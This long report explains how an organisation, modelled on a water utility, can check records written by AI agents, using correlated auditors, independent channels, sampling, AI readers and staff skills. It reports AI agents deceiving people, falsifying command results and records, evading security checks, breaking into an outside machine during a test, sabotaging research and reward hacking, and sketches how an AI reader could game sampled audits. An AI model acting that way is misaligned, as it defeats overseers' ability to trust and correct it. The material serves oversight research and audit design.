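Suppose the utility uses one AI agent to match invoices with deliveries and another, built on the same model family, to audit the first. A misleading note in an invoice that fools the first agent is likely to fool the second as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the beta-factor model to estimate how much such an auditor adds. They consider only faults that the first agent has already missed, and ask how often the second would catch them. Most of the results depend on numbers that they chose or borrowed, not on tests of real audits:

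| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| An auditor from the same model family catches 9.9% of the missed faults | An assumed β of 0.90 |
| An auditor from another company's family catches 50.9% | A β of 0.46, calculated from Kohli's panel, which judged sentences and not audits |
| Another company's models plus a program with fixed rules catch 85.9% | An assumed β of 0.05, from an engineering standard for electronic equipment |
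| An internal team with a same-family auditor catches and reports 5.9% | The β of 0.90, and an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what the auditor catches |
| More auditors from the same family soon stop helping | The assumption that some faults defeat every model in that family |

All the percentages also assume that each agent misses 10% of faults on its own. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against using the magnitudes to predict how real systems will perform. When they vary the two assumptions behind the 5.9%, it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 85.9% is similarly uncertain, and falls back to 50.9% if the fixed rules do not cover a fault and the models are at least as correlated as Kohli's.

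The last row of the table depends on what explains the correlation in Kohli's panel. Nearly 5% of faults could escape every auditor, in which case nine auditors would miss about 4.6%. Or faults could range gradually from easy to hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which case nine would miss about 0.9%. Comparing auditors in pairs cannot settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same result for two auditors and differ only from the third onwards. The utility could test this by planting known errors in copies of its invoices and counting how many escape one, two, three and more auditors.

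The model leaves out errors that the human audit team finds on its own, and it assigns no penalty to false alarms. Its ranking is more believable than its percentages. With the assumed values, an internal team that uses other companies' AI models, a program with fixed rules and well-protected records catches and reports at least 51.6% of faults of every kind considered. Hiring an outside firm does not help much if it uses the utility's own AI model family, because it may then catch and report as little as 8.9%.

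### Listing what the channels share

A shared cause of failure is easier to find by reviewing a design than by investigating an accident. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system, a main part and its two backups. Asking what the three parts had in common, including their location, might have revealed the problem earlier.

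The utility can start with one claim, such as "the water leaving this works had enough chlorine last month", and list what each evidence channel for it depends on:

| Channel | Sensor | Network | Software | Model | Staff | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' monthly report | Outlet probe | Works network | Main database | Model A | None | Utility |
| AI auditor | Outlet probe | Works network | Main database | Model B | Audit team | Utility |
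| Independent meter | Second probe | None | Meter's own memory | None | Technician | Utility |
| Laboratory's field test | Portable kit | None | Laboratory's system | Model B | Laboratory staff | Regulator |
| Residents' tests | Test strips | Phone network | Online form | None | Volunteers | University |

The manager then goes down each column and asks which channels would be wrong if that component failed or the agents controlled it. The first two rows differ only in the model and the staff, so the AI auditor would miss a bad probe, a corrupted network or a falsified database. Model B also appears twice, because the laboratory uses it to write up its results. If the utility wants the laboratory to check the AI auditor, it should ask for the handwritten field sheets.

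Six columns will not cover every shared cause of failure. The technician may calibrate both probes with the same bottle of reference solution. Everyone may use one person's definition of "enough chlorine", and a mistake in it would affect even a simple program with no AI. The manager should ask where each component came from and add a column when two channels have something else in common, such as a location or a power supply.

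The agents should not compile the list. Contracts, invoices, network diagrams and a walk through the works can confirm much of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend recording the software and settings that are running, because a safety program once shipped with most of its rules switched off. They also limit the independence grade of any auditor whose supplier will not disclose which model it uses. A cautious manager could treat an unknown component as a shared one.

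A practical test can find shared dependencies that are missing from the list. The utility could disconnect the works network for ten minutes and see which channels stop, or put a known solution in front of one probe and see which reports change. The list is wrong if a supposedly independent meter stops reporting when the network is disconnected.

### What to do when channels disagree

Knight and Leveson describe two systems with a planned response to disagreement between programs, so no one had to know which program was right before making things safe. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

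A water company has no red signal, since cutting off a town's water can also do harm. Suppose the outlet needs at least 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Three probes on the works network read 0.50, and a technician's handheld meter reads 0.10. She could respond as follows:

1. She switches to a safe fallback, such as manual dosing by a person who watches the handheld meter.
2. She copies the raw records from every channel before she asks the agents for an explanation, because an agent that knows about the disagreement could change the records to fit.
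3. She looks for ordinary causes, such as different units, different sampling times or a meter overdue for calibration.
4. She measures again with an instrument that shares nothing with either side, such as a test kit from the laboratory.
5. She follows the records back from the report towards the probe until she finds where the two accounts separate.
6. She writes down the cause, or records the disagreement as unexplained. An agent's statement that the handheld meter was faulty does not close the case.

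Averaging the four readings gives 0.40, which is safely above the limit but almost certainly wrong, because the water has either 0.50, as the probes show, or 0.10, as the handheld meter shows. A majority vote is worse, because it gives 0.50 by treating three probes on one network as independent sources. Weighting each channel by its past accuracy also fails, since an agent could report accurately for years and falsify only the readings that matter.

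Averaging is the right way to handle independent random errors, which is why economists can combine growth figures with night lights. If three meters read 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 and each is accurate to 0.03, their average is a better estimate than any single reading. Deliberate tampering is not random, and an agent that knows the utility averages its channels can work out how much to exaggerate to cancel an honest low reading. The utility should therefore decide in advance how large a difference measurement error can explain, and investigate any larger difference instead of averaging the readings.

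Agreement needs checking too. Engineers have sometimes tested software by running two versions and assuming both are right whenever they agree, which hides every error the versions share. The utility should occasionally pick a day when all its channels agreed and compare their readings with the best direct measurement it can make.

### When another channel makes things worse

Every new channel brings false alarms. If one channel raises a false alarm on 1% of days, staff will investigate about four a year. With five such channels, they will have at least one false alarm on about 18 days a year if the alarms are independent. The manager could wait until two channels agree, which would reduce the false alarms to about one day in three years. But she would then ignore every fault that only one channel can detect, and unlike channels are used to find those faults.

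A better rule is to keep the first response simple. After one alarm, someone takes a second reading, and staff investigate fully only if the difference is confirmed or unexplained. This works as long as staff have time for the second reading, so the utility should count the alarms they leave unanswered.

New channels also need maintenance, and a set of different channels needs more of it than a set of copies. Ten identical probes need one kind of spare part and one training course, while five different instruments may need five of each. A poorly maintained channel can be worse than none if people trust it. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the vote more accurate.

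Separate versions used to be expensive in software as well. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost around N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. This lowers the cost of the kind of diversity that Ron and colleagues tested, in which the programs still failed together, but not the cost of a technician's visit.

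If the budget is fixed, each new channel also takes resources from the others. Suppose the utility can maintain one meter well enough that it misses 10% of faults, or three meters badly enough that each misses 25%. If the three were independent, together they would miss 1.6%. At a β of 0.2, they would miss about 5.9%, still better than the single meter. At a β of 0.5, they would miss about 12.8%, which is worse than the single meter. Before buying the other two, the utility should find out whether all three would share the same technician, solution and network.

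## What the checks cost and how far AI readers can stretch them

Once a utility has bought a meter, it pays only a little each month to maintain it, but it pays people every time they read records or visit a treatment works. AI systems can also produce records much faster than a utility can hire people to check them. A manager planning a budget therefore needs to know which costs grow with the volume of records and how much of the reading another AI system can do.

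### What one check costs

Anyone can read a ballot in seconds, so ballots are quick to check. Clinical trials need a slower comparison called source-data verification, in which a monitor visits a hospital and compares entries in the trial's database with the patients' medical records. In 2014 Nicole Sheetz and colleagues reviewed 1,168 trials and found that these comparisons had led to corrections in about 1.1% of the data. A monitor who checked everything would compare roughly 90 entries for each one she corrected. Since 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged companies to concentrate on the data that matter most.

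Nuclear inspections cost far more. In recent years the IAEA has spent roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, and its inspectors have spent around 14,000 days a year in the field. That is more than €10,000 per field day, although the budget also pays for laboratories, cameras and office staff.

| Check | Unit | Approximate cost | Main reason for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election audit | One ballot | 4 minutes of staff time, if two people take 2 minutes | Finding the ballot |
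| Clinical trial | One corrected entry | 90 comparisons | Errors are uncommon |
| Pollution audit in Gujarat | One plant, three visits | 45,000 rupees | Travel and sampling |
| Road test of diesel emissions | One car | $23,000 | Equipment and engineers |
| Nuclear safeguards | One day in the field | Over €10,000 | Experts, travel and laboratories |

The units are too different for a ranking. One ballot answers one simple question, while a day at a nuclear plant may settle dozens.

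### Sample size, travel and rare events

Random sampling remains practical as the number of records grows. If the example utility's auditor needs five minutes to compare a record with the controller's memory, checking 299 records takes her about 25 hours. If the agents start writing ten million records a year instead of one million, she still needs to check only 299. Checking all of the original million would take her about 83,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work.

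The checks take longer when she wants more detailed answers. To draw a separate conclusion about each of the utility's 12 treatment works, she needs 299 records from each, which takes about 300 hours in total. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one record in 10,000, she needs nearly 30,000 records and 2,500 hours.

Sampling does little to reduce the time that site visits take. If two inspectors spend half a day at each works every month, they use about 1,150 hours a year, and each new works adds 96. If the utility visits less often, it will miss more of the problems that last only a few weeks.

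Expert reading is slow because a single item can be very long. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors 90 minutes of active work for each research project, and the auditors still missed most of what they were looking for. At 90 minutes each, a sample of 299 projects would take about 450 hours.

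### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The records of the Hugging Face attack were far too long for the three investigators available. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits.

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were several times longer, but even if each had been only a million tokens, reading all of them once would have taken 65,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work.

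Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which managed large trees of other agents. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits (the prepaid allowance for running a model), or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators took no payment. At the higher rate, 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take just over three minutes to process.

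The main part of the analysis was twelve sweeps through all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. In each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to parts of the transcripts, and wrote a report.

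The agents' reports soon became too much to read as well, running to well over a thousand pages. The investigators had little time to use the results of three sweeps, including most of the results from the sweep on evading security checks. They tried to check the agents' claims by hand, but a short extract from a transcript often made no sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer to the agents on many points.

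A second AI opinion did not always help. After one agent played down a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code, the investigators asked another agent to review the case. The second agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

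An AI reader can also miss something because nobody asked about it. The first sweep for deception missed the false command results that some agents had put in their transcripts. The investigators found these in follow-up work and then added a sweep for tampering. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

Some of the AI's work was easier to test. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so AI agents wrote software to estimate them from moments when an attacking agent had seen a clock. When the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the true times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

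### Tracing a hundred messages back to their authors

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an AI agent search for the transcript in which each was written. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, the agent traced only three. OpenAI's more thorough search traced six, and a larger test estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

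OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages and repeated the search. This time the agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six others, it found the likely author but not the action, in several cases because the transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity.

If 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages come from agents in the collection, the true share is probably between 94.6% and almost 100%. For the 93 exact matches, the range is 86% to 97%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their collection included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

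Financial auditors use the same test for omission. It works here because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. It can't detect agents that never wrote on the board. An AI agent also did the tracing, but a person can confirm a claimed match by opening one transcript at one point, which is much easier than searching 1,300 of them.

### The set that Anthropic's search missed

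In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched a much larger collection of 141,000 evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The company relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

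The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made the target of a hacking exercise unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into someone else's machine and continued until it ran out of tokens.

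A more accurate AI reader would not have helped if it never received the right transcripts. Anthropic needed a source other than the search, such as network settings or bills for computing time, to list every test with internet access. Under the detection formula, tracing 299 random entries from that list would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing test if 1% of the tests were missing.

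### How often AI auditors are wrong

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ask how the Hugging Face investigators could know that their AI was telling the truth about the other AI. One way to find out is to test an AI auditor on records for which people already know the answer.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures from one such study. GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work). Detection rates for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) were between 71% and 81%, but all those cases were artificial. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 60% of the alarms a person reviewed would be mistaken.

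*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports better results on the narrower problem of detecting benchmark runs in which an agent reached its answer without doing the work. The researchers checked by hand every run flagged for two of the models, 14 for one and 49 for the other, and confirmed them all. This check can find false alarms but not misses, so they also inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done could explain the answer. It also flagged 2 of the 45 in which the agent's code had written the answer itself.

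With so few planted cases, the detector's true catch rate could be anywhere from 82% to 99%. The researchers also knew what kind of cheating they were planting, and an agent may invent another kind.

The detector sometimes gave no verdict, and the researchers did not count those runs as clean. It flagged 25.8% of all runs by Google's Gemini, but the cheating rate could be as high as 54.6% if every run without a verdict also involved cheating. The utility should report a similar range when its AI reader fails to finish some records.

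AI auditors do much worse when someone has carefully hidden the problem. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, human auditors with AI assistance caught 51% of the sabotaged research projects at one threshold and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. At a lower threshold, they caught 82% of the sabotaged projects but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, these auditors would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. The models seem to have done better, but the study is too small to be sure.

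People can still improve on the results of a good AI auditor. When Anthropic tested its audit on three models it knew to be saboteurs, the automated auditor identified only one. The evidence against the other two came from a person who read some of the transcripts the auditor had scored as most worrying.

Accuracy on single records is also not enough if the evidence is spread over many. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that an AI judge that reads one record at a time misses failures that appear only when several are compared. At the utility, an agent that doses slightly too little after every scheduled reading might leave a thousand records that each look normal. Telling an agent to explore the whole collection does not work when the collection is large.

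### More alarms than people can review

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the problem is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. Suppose 2% of the utility's million records are false, and its AI reader catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 4% of the true ones.

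| Share of records that are false | False records caught | True records flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,000 | 39,200 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 39,960 | 42 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 39,996 | 421 |

In the first row, people would have to review 58,200 alarms. At five minutes each, that is 4,850 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. In the last row, the work would still take nearly two full-time jobs, and almost all of it would be wasted. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the projects their human auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged.

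If the utility bought a reader that caught every false record in the first row, people would have 1,000 more alarms to review, all of them real cases. If it instead bought one that raised half as many false alarms, they would have 19,600 fewer alarms to review, which would save almost a whole job's worth of work. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude from a theoretical model that when there are too few human reviewers, an AI monitor's false-alarm rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations.

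If the reviewers can't keep up with the alarms, they should read a random sample of the lower-ranked ones as well as those the AI ranks highest, because an AI reader that consistently underrates one kind of falsehood would keep it at the bottom of the queue. The sample also lets them estimate what they are leaving unread.

More reviewers would help, but qualified people are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most advanced models, and say the number of audit providers must grow rapidly without losing quality. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

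They also recommend automating audit procedures wherever possible, and suggest that AI could give auditors summaries of information too sensitive for them to see directly. But the auditors would again be relying on what an AI reports, so someone would need permission to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

### Joining AI readings to a few human ones

An imperfect AI reader can still help estimate how many records are false. The AI reads every record, people read a small random sample of the same records, and they use the differences to correct the AI's total. Statisticians have used this approach, called double sampling, since Jerzy Neyman described it in 1938. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version for machine-learning models, called prediction-powered inference.

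Score each record 1 if the reader judges it false and 0 if not. The estimate is:

AI's average over all records + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

Suppose the AI flags 2.0% of the utility's million records as false. The auditor draws 1,000 of the million at random and compares them with the controller's memory. She agrees with every flag the AI raised in her sample, but finds 5 false records that it missed. Those 5 are 0.5% of the sample, so she adds 0.5% to the AI's 2.0% and estimates that 2.5% of all the records are false.

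The AI's average has no sampling error because it covers every record. All the uncertainty comes from the correction, and its standard error is:

√(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

If she had ignored the AI and found 25 false records in her 1,000, she would also have estimated 2.5%, but with a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000), or 0.49 points. To get the standard error down to 0.22 points without the AI, she would have to read about 4,900 records. The AI saves her from reading about 3,900 of those, which would take about 325 hours at five minutes each.

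The saving depends on how often the two readers disagree. When faults are uncommon, adding the AI's readings makes the estimate more precise than the human sample alone only if the AI's misses and false alarms together number fewer than the false records. The reader that produced 58,200 alarms is wrong about roughly 4% of records, mostly through false alarms, but only 2% of records are false. Adding its readings would therefore make the estimate less precise.

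The auditor can fix this by giving the AI less weight:

human average + w × (AI's average over all records − AI's average in the sample)

Setting w to 1 gives the earlier estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI scores. The best w is the covariance of the human and AI scores divided by the variance of the AI scores, and the auditor can estimate both from her sample. For the AI reader with many false alarms, the best w is about 0.33.

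| AI reader | Human sample alone | AI at full weight | AI at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 0.5% of records, no false alarms | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Catches 95% of false records, flags 4% of true ones | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The figures are standard errors in percentage points for a sample of 1,000. Even at the best weight, the reader that raises many false alarms gives only a modest improvement.

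### When the estimate misleads

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when people find very few misses. If the auditor had found none, it would give a standard error of zero, as if she knew the answer exactly. But the AI could have missed 0.3% of the records, or about 3,000, and a sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Even with 5 misses, the usual range of about two standard errors either side is 2.1% to 2.9%, while an exact calculation for the misses gives about 2.2% to 3.2%.

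A worse failure occurs if the AI reader can identify which records people will check. Suppose 2.5% of records are false, and the AI judges the 1,000 sampled records correctly but flags only 1.0% of the rest. The auditor finds no disagreement in her sample, so the correction is zero and she reports 1.0%. She could notice that the AI flagged 25 records in her sample, when about 10 would be expected from its overall rate. But the AI could hide that difference by flagging enough true records elsewhere to bring the overall rate up to 2.5%. The estimate would then be right, but the list of flagged records would be wrong.

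The utility should therefore store the AI's verdicts on all the records somewhere the AI can't change them, and only then draw the random sample. Merced's auditors did this when they posted their ballot readings before drawing a sample. The auditor should also judge each record before seeing the AI's verdict, because otherwise she may simply agree with it.

The method can correct only the AI errors that people can recognise. If the auditor and the AI both accept a forged record, their scores agree and the correction does not account for the forgery. This is a minor problem when the auditor can compare a chlorine entry with the controller's memory, but it would be a serious one for work like the research projects in Shenoy and colleagues' study, where the human auditors missed so much that their verdicts could not serve as a reference.

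The method also cannot show that nothing serious has happened. If the agents falsified only the ten records about the stalled dosing pump, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss them all. An AI reader that reads all million records might find all ten, and a person could then confirm them in an hour. But if the AI reader reports finding none, the auditor's sample is far too small for her to check whether it is right.

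## Keeping people able to measure

An auditor can correct an AI reader's total only if her own readings are right. Getting them right takes practice, an employer who pays for the work, and reliable data to compare them with. A utility or government can lose all three while its AI-written figures still look normal.

### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots in the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

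Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021, then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors, 795 from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

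The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Treating every colonoscopy as independent gives the same range, so the interval may be too narrow for a study of only 19 doctors. It is unclear whether AI was the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says different patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against blaming AI alone. The centres were much busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, and hurried doctors may miss more.

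A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in these shares of their colonoscopies:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
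|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. For the experienced doctors, the results were consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most with, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even reports that trainees who learned with AI did better later. Skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven.

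The US Navy let a manual skill lapse and then had to revive it. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars. It began teaching the subject again in 2015 because an enemy could jam GPS or break into the ship's computers. A good navigator with a sextant gets within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to a few metres, but the sextant is still a useful backup because it needs no signal that an enemy could jam.

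### Price collectors and household surveys

Skilled people also need someone to employ them. Every month, hundreds of US government employees check prices for the consumer price index, the country's main measure of inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped these checks in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo in 2025, and suspended about 15% of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas. NewsNation's *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom* reports that the bureau blamed a staffing shortage during a federal hiring freeze.

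The bureau estimated that leaving out the three cities would have changed the national 12-month inflation rate by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. That estimate did not cover the 15% cut elsewhere, and the bureau had not measured the effect on local figures or individual products.

When a price is missing, statisticians estimate it from similar ones. If they can't find a close match, they use a less similar product or another region. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that this weaker method accounted for 9% of estimated prices (not of all prices in the index) in February 2025 and 36% in August.

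A lapse in federal funding then stopped price collection completely from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics decided not to collect October's prices afterwards, because doing so would have been expensive and possibly inaccurate. In later calculations, it carried earlier prices forward as if they had not changed. This also affected the rent figures for April 2026, because the bureau compares each home's rent with its rent six months earlier.

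The bureau could not publish an overall 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 because it had no October 2025 index. Foster (2026), in *The Bureau of Labor Statistics says electricity prices rose 0.9% in October*, notes that the bureau's summary table gave yearly changes only for petrol, new vehicles and used vehicles.

Poorer countries have fewer alternatives when a survey stops. Since 1984, the Demographic and Health Surveys had measured births, child deaths, nutrition and disease in about 90 countries, largely with American money. The US government ended its funding in February 2025, while some surveys were still under way. The Gates Foundation later provided temporary funding to finish some of them. In countries that officially register few births and deaths, a household survey may be the only way to check the government's claims about them.

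Even a fully funded survey needs people to answer it. The Congressional Research Service reports that response rates for the US price surveys have fallen over two decades, though they have partly recovered since the pandemic. Revisions to the figures have not become noticeably larger, which suggests that the damage so far may be small. The problem was more serious in Britain, where fewer than one in five households approached for the Office for National Statistics' Labour Force Survey took part in 2023. The office suspended its estimates from the survey that October and resumed them in February 2024 with a warning to treat them cautiously.

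### Records from before generative AI

Some reference data cannot be replaced. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors have used steel from ships that sank before 1945, because steel made after the first nuclear tests contained traces of fallout. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming named a website after this "low-background steel". The site lists collections of text, pictures and code that people made before AI-generated material became common.

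GitHub's Arctic Code Vault is a copy of public software from February 2020, which the company stored on film in a disused mine in Svalbard. The wordfreq project tracked how often people used different words in many languages. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI-written text had made the web a poor guide to human language. Its data run to about 2021.

These archives can show how people wrote before generative AI, but not how they write now. They can also help test whether a detector wrongly flags human writing. Old records can still be false, as McKesson's forged invoices were.

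The example utility's archive holds the flow-meter readings that staff recorded before the agents took over. The electricity check depends on these readings, so if an agent edits them, every later comparison will be wrong. The utility should keep a copy offline and publish its hash. It should also have staff read some meters every year, because new pumps will eventually make the old readings a poor guide.

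### What a firm learns from missed audits

Firms may notice when their inspector loses staff. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is still able to work. A "constrained" inspector rarely manages an audit, while a "functioning" one audits more often and can choose how much effort to make. Some firms always comply, but "strategic" firms break the rules when they benefit from it.

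In his numerical example, a constrained inspector completes an audit in 2% of periods. A functioning one does so in 20% with low effort and 80% with high effort. Suppose the firm thinks the two kinds of inspector are equally likely and expects a functioning one to try hard:

1. The firm expects an audit with probability 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 41%.
2. No audit happens. This is 4.9 times as likely with a constrained inspector (0.98/0.20), so the firm now puts the chance that its inspector is constrained at 83%.
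3. It therefore expects an audit next time with a probability of only 15%.

An audit detects 90% of violations, and being caught costs the firm five times what it gains by violating. Under the inspection game's rule, a firm that cares only about the present will violate if the chance of an audit is below 22%. One missed audit is therefore enough to make it violate, even if the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as she can. She has good reason to keep trying, because a violation is now likely, but the firm can't see her effort.

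A completed audit has the opposite effect. If the next audit takes place and finds nothing, the firm raises its estimate of the chance of another from 15% to about 71%, assuming a functioning inspector keeps trying hard.

Firms that care about the future are less tempted to violate, because in the model a detected violation ends the relationship and all later profits. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits will still lead every strategic firm to violate while every functioning inspector makes the maximum effort. In his example, 61 missed audits are enough if the firm values the next period half as much as the present one, and 9,892 are enough if it values it 99% as much. These numbers are large partly because the proof has to hold even if the inspector made little effort earlier, so the trap could start sooner. The proof does not show that such a run of missed audits is likely.

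The result depends on several assumptions, including that the firm can see when audits don't happen and that a functioning inspector, even a lazy one, audits more often than a constrained one. Lukyanov has no data on real inspectors. At the utility, agents that can see requests for original records might draw a similar conclusion if months pass without one. The auditor could prevent this by regularly completing a few audits and letting the agents see that they took place.

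### Why checking may become the scarce part of the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make work cheap to do much faster than it makes work cheap to check. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is:

w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience. Ten times as much computing power cuts the cost of automation by 90% but does not change this formula. A chlorine reading is cheap to verify because a second meter gives an answer within minutes, while bad advice about which pipes to replace may take ten years to show. More experience makes checking faster, but if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, each check still becomes more expensive.

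Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate many tasks that they can't afford to verify, because the savings go to the company and much of the risk falls on others. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink. Beginners learn by doing routine work, which is the easiest work to automate. In the model, experience grows at a rate proportional to:

(study)^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ)

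The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much study matters compared with practice, and σ measures how realistic the simulation is. Existing experience also fades. If γ is 0.5 and routine work falls by three quarters with no simulation to replace it, people gain experience half as fast. If routine work disappears, study alone builds no experience. Experts may also speed up their own replacement, because companies can train AI systems on their corrections.

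As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in their August 2026 update. Both figures fit the theory, but they measure employment, not people's ability to check AI-run processes.

The argument is stronger for work like AI research, where human auditors missed much of the sabotage, than for simple records, where the random sample an auditor needs hardly grows with the number of records. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can make checking cheaper but warn that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

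### Proposals for keeping the ability

Companies could require people to do a fixed share of the work by hand. Catalini and colleagues want companies to pay for apprenticeships and to use no more AI labour than people can verify, but they do not propose a percentage. Checking 5% of the utility's million records by hand would take about 4,200 hours a year at five minutes each, or more than two full-time jobs. Checking a fixed number of records would take far less time, and the workload would not grow with the agents' output. The evidence for a quota is weak. The Polish doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so if AI did reduce their skill, a large share of unaided work did not prevent it.

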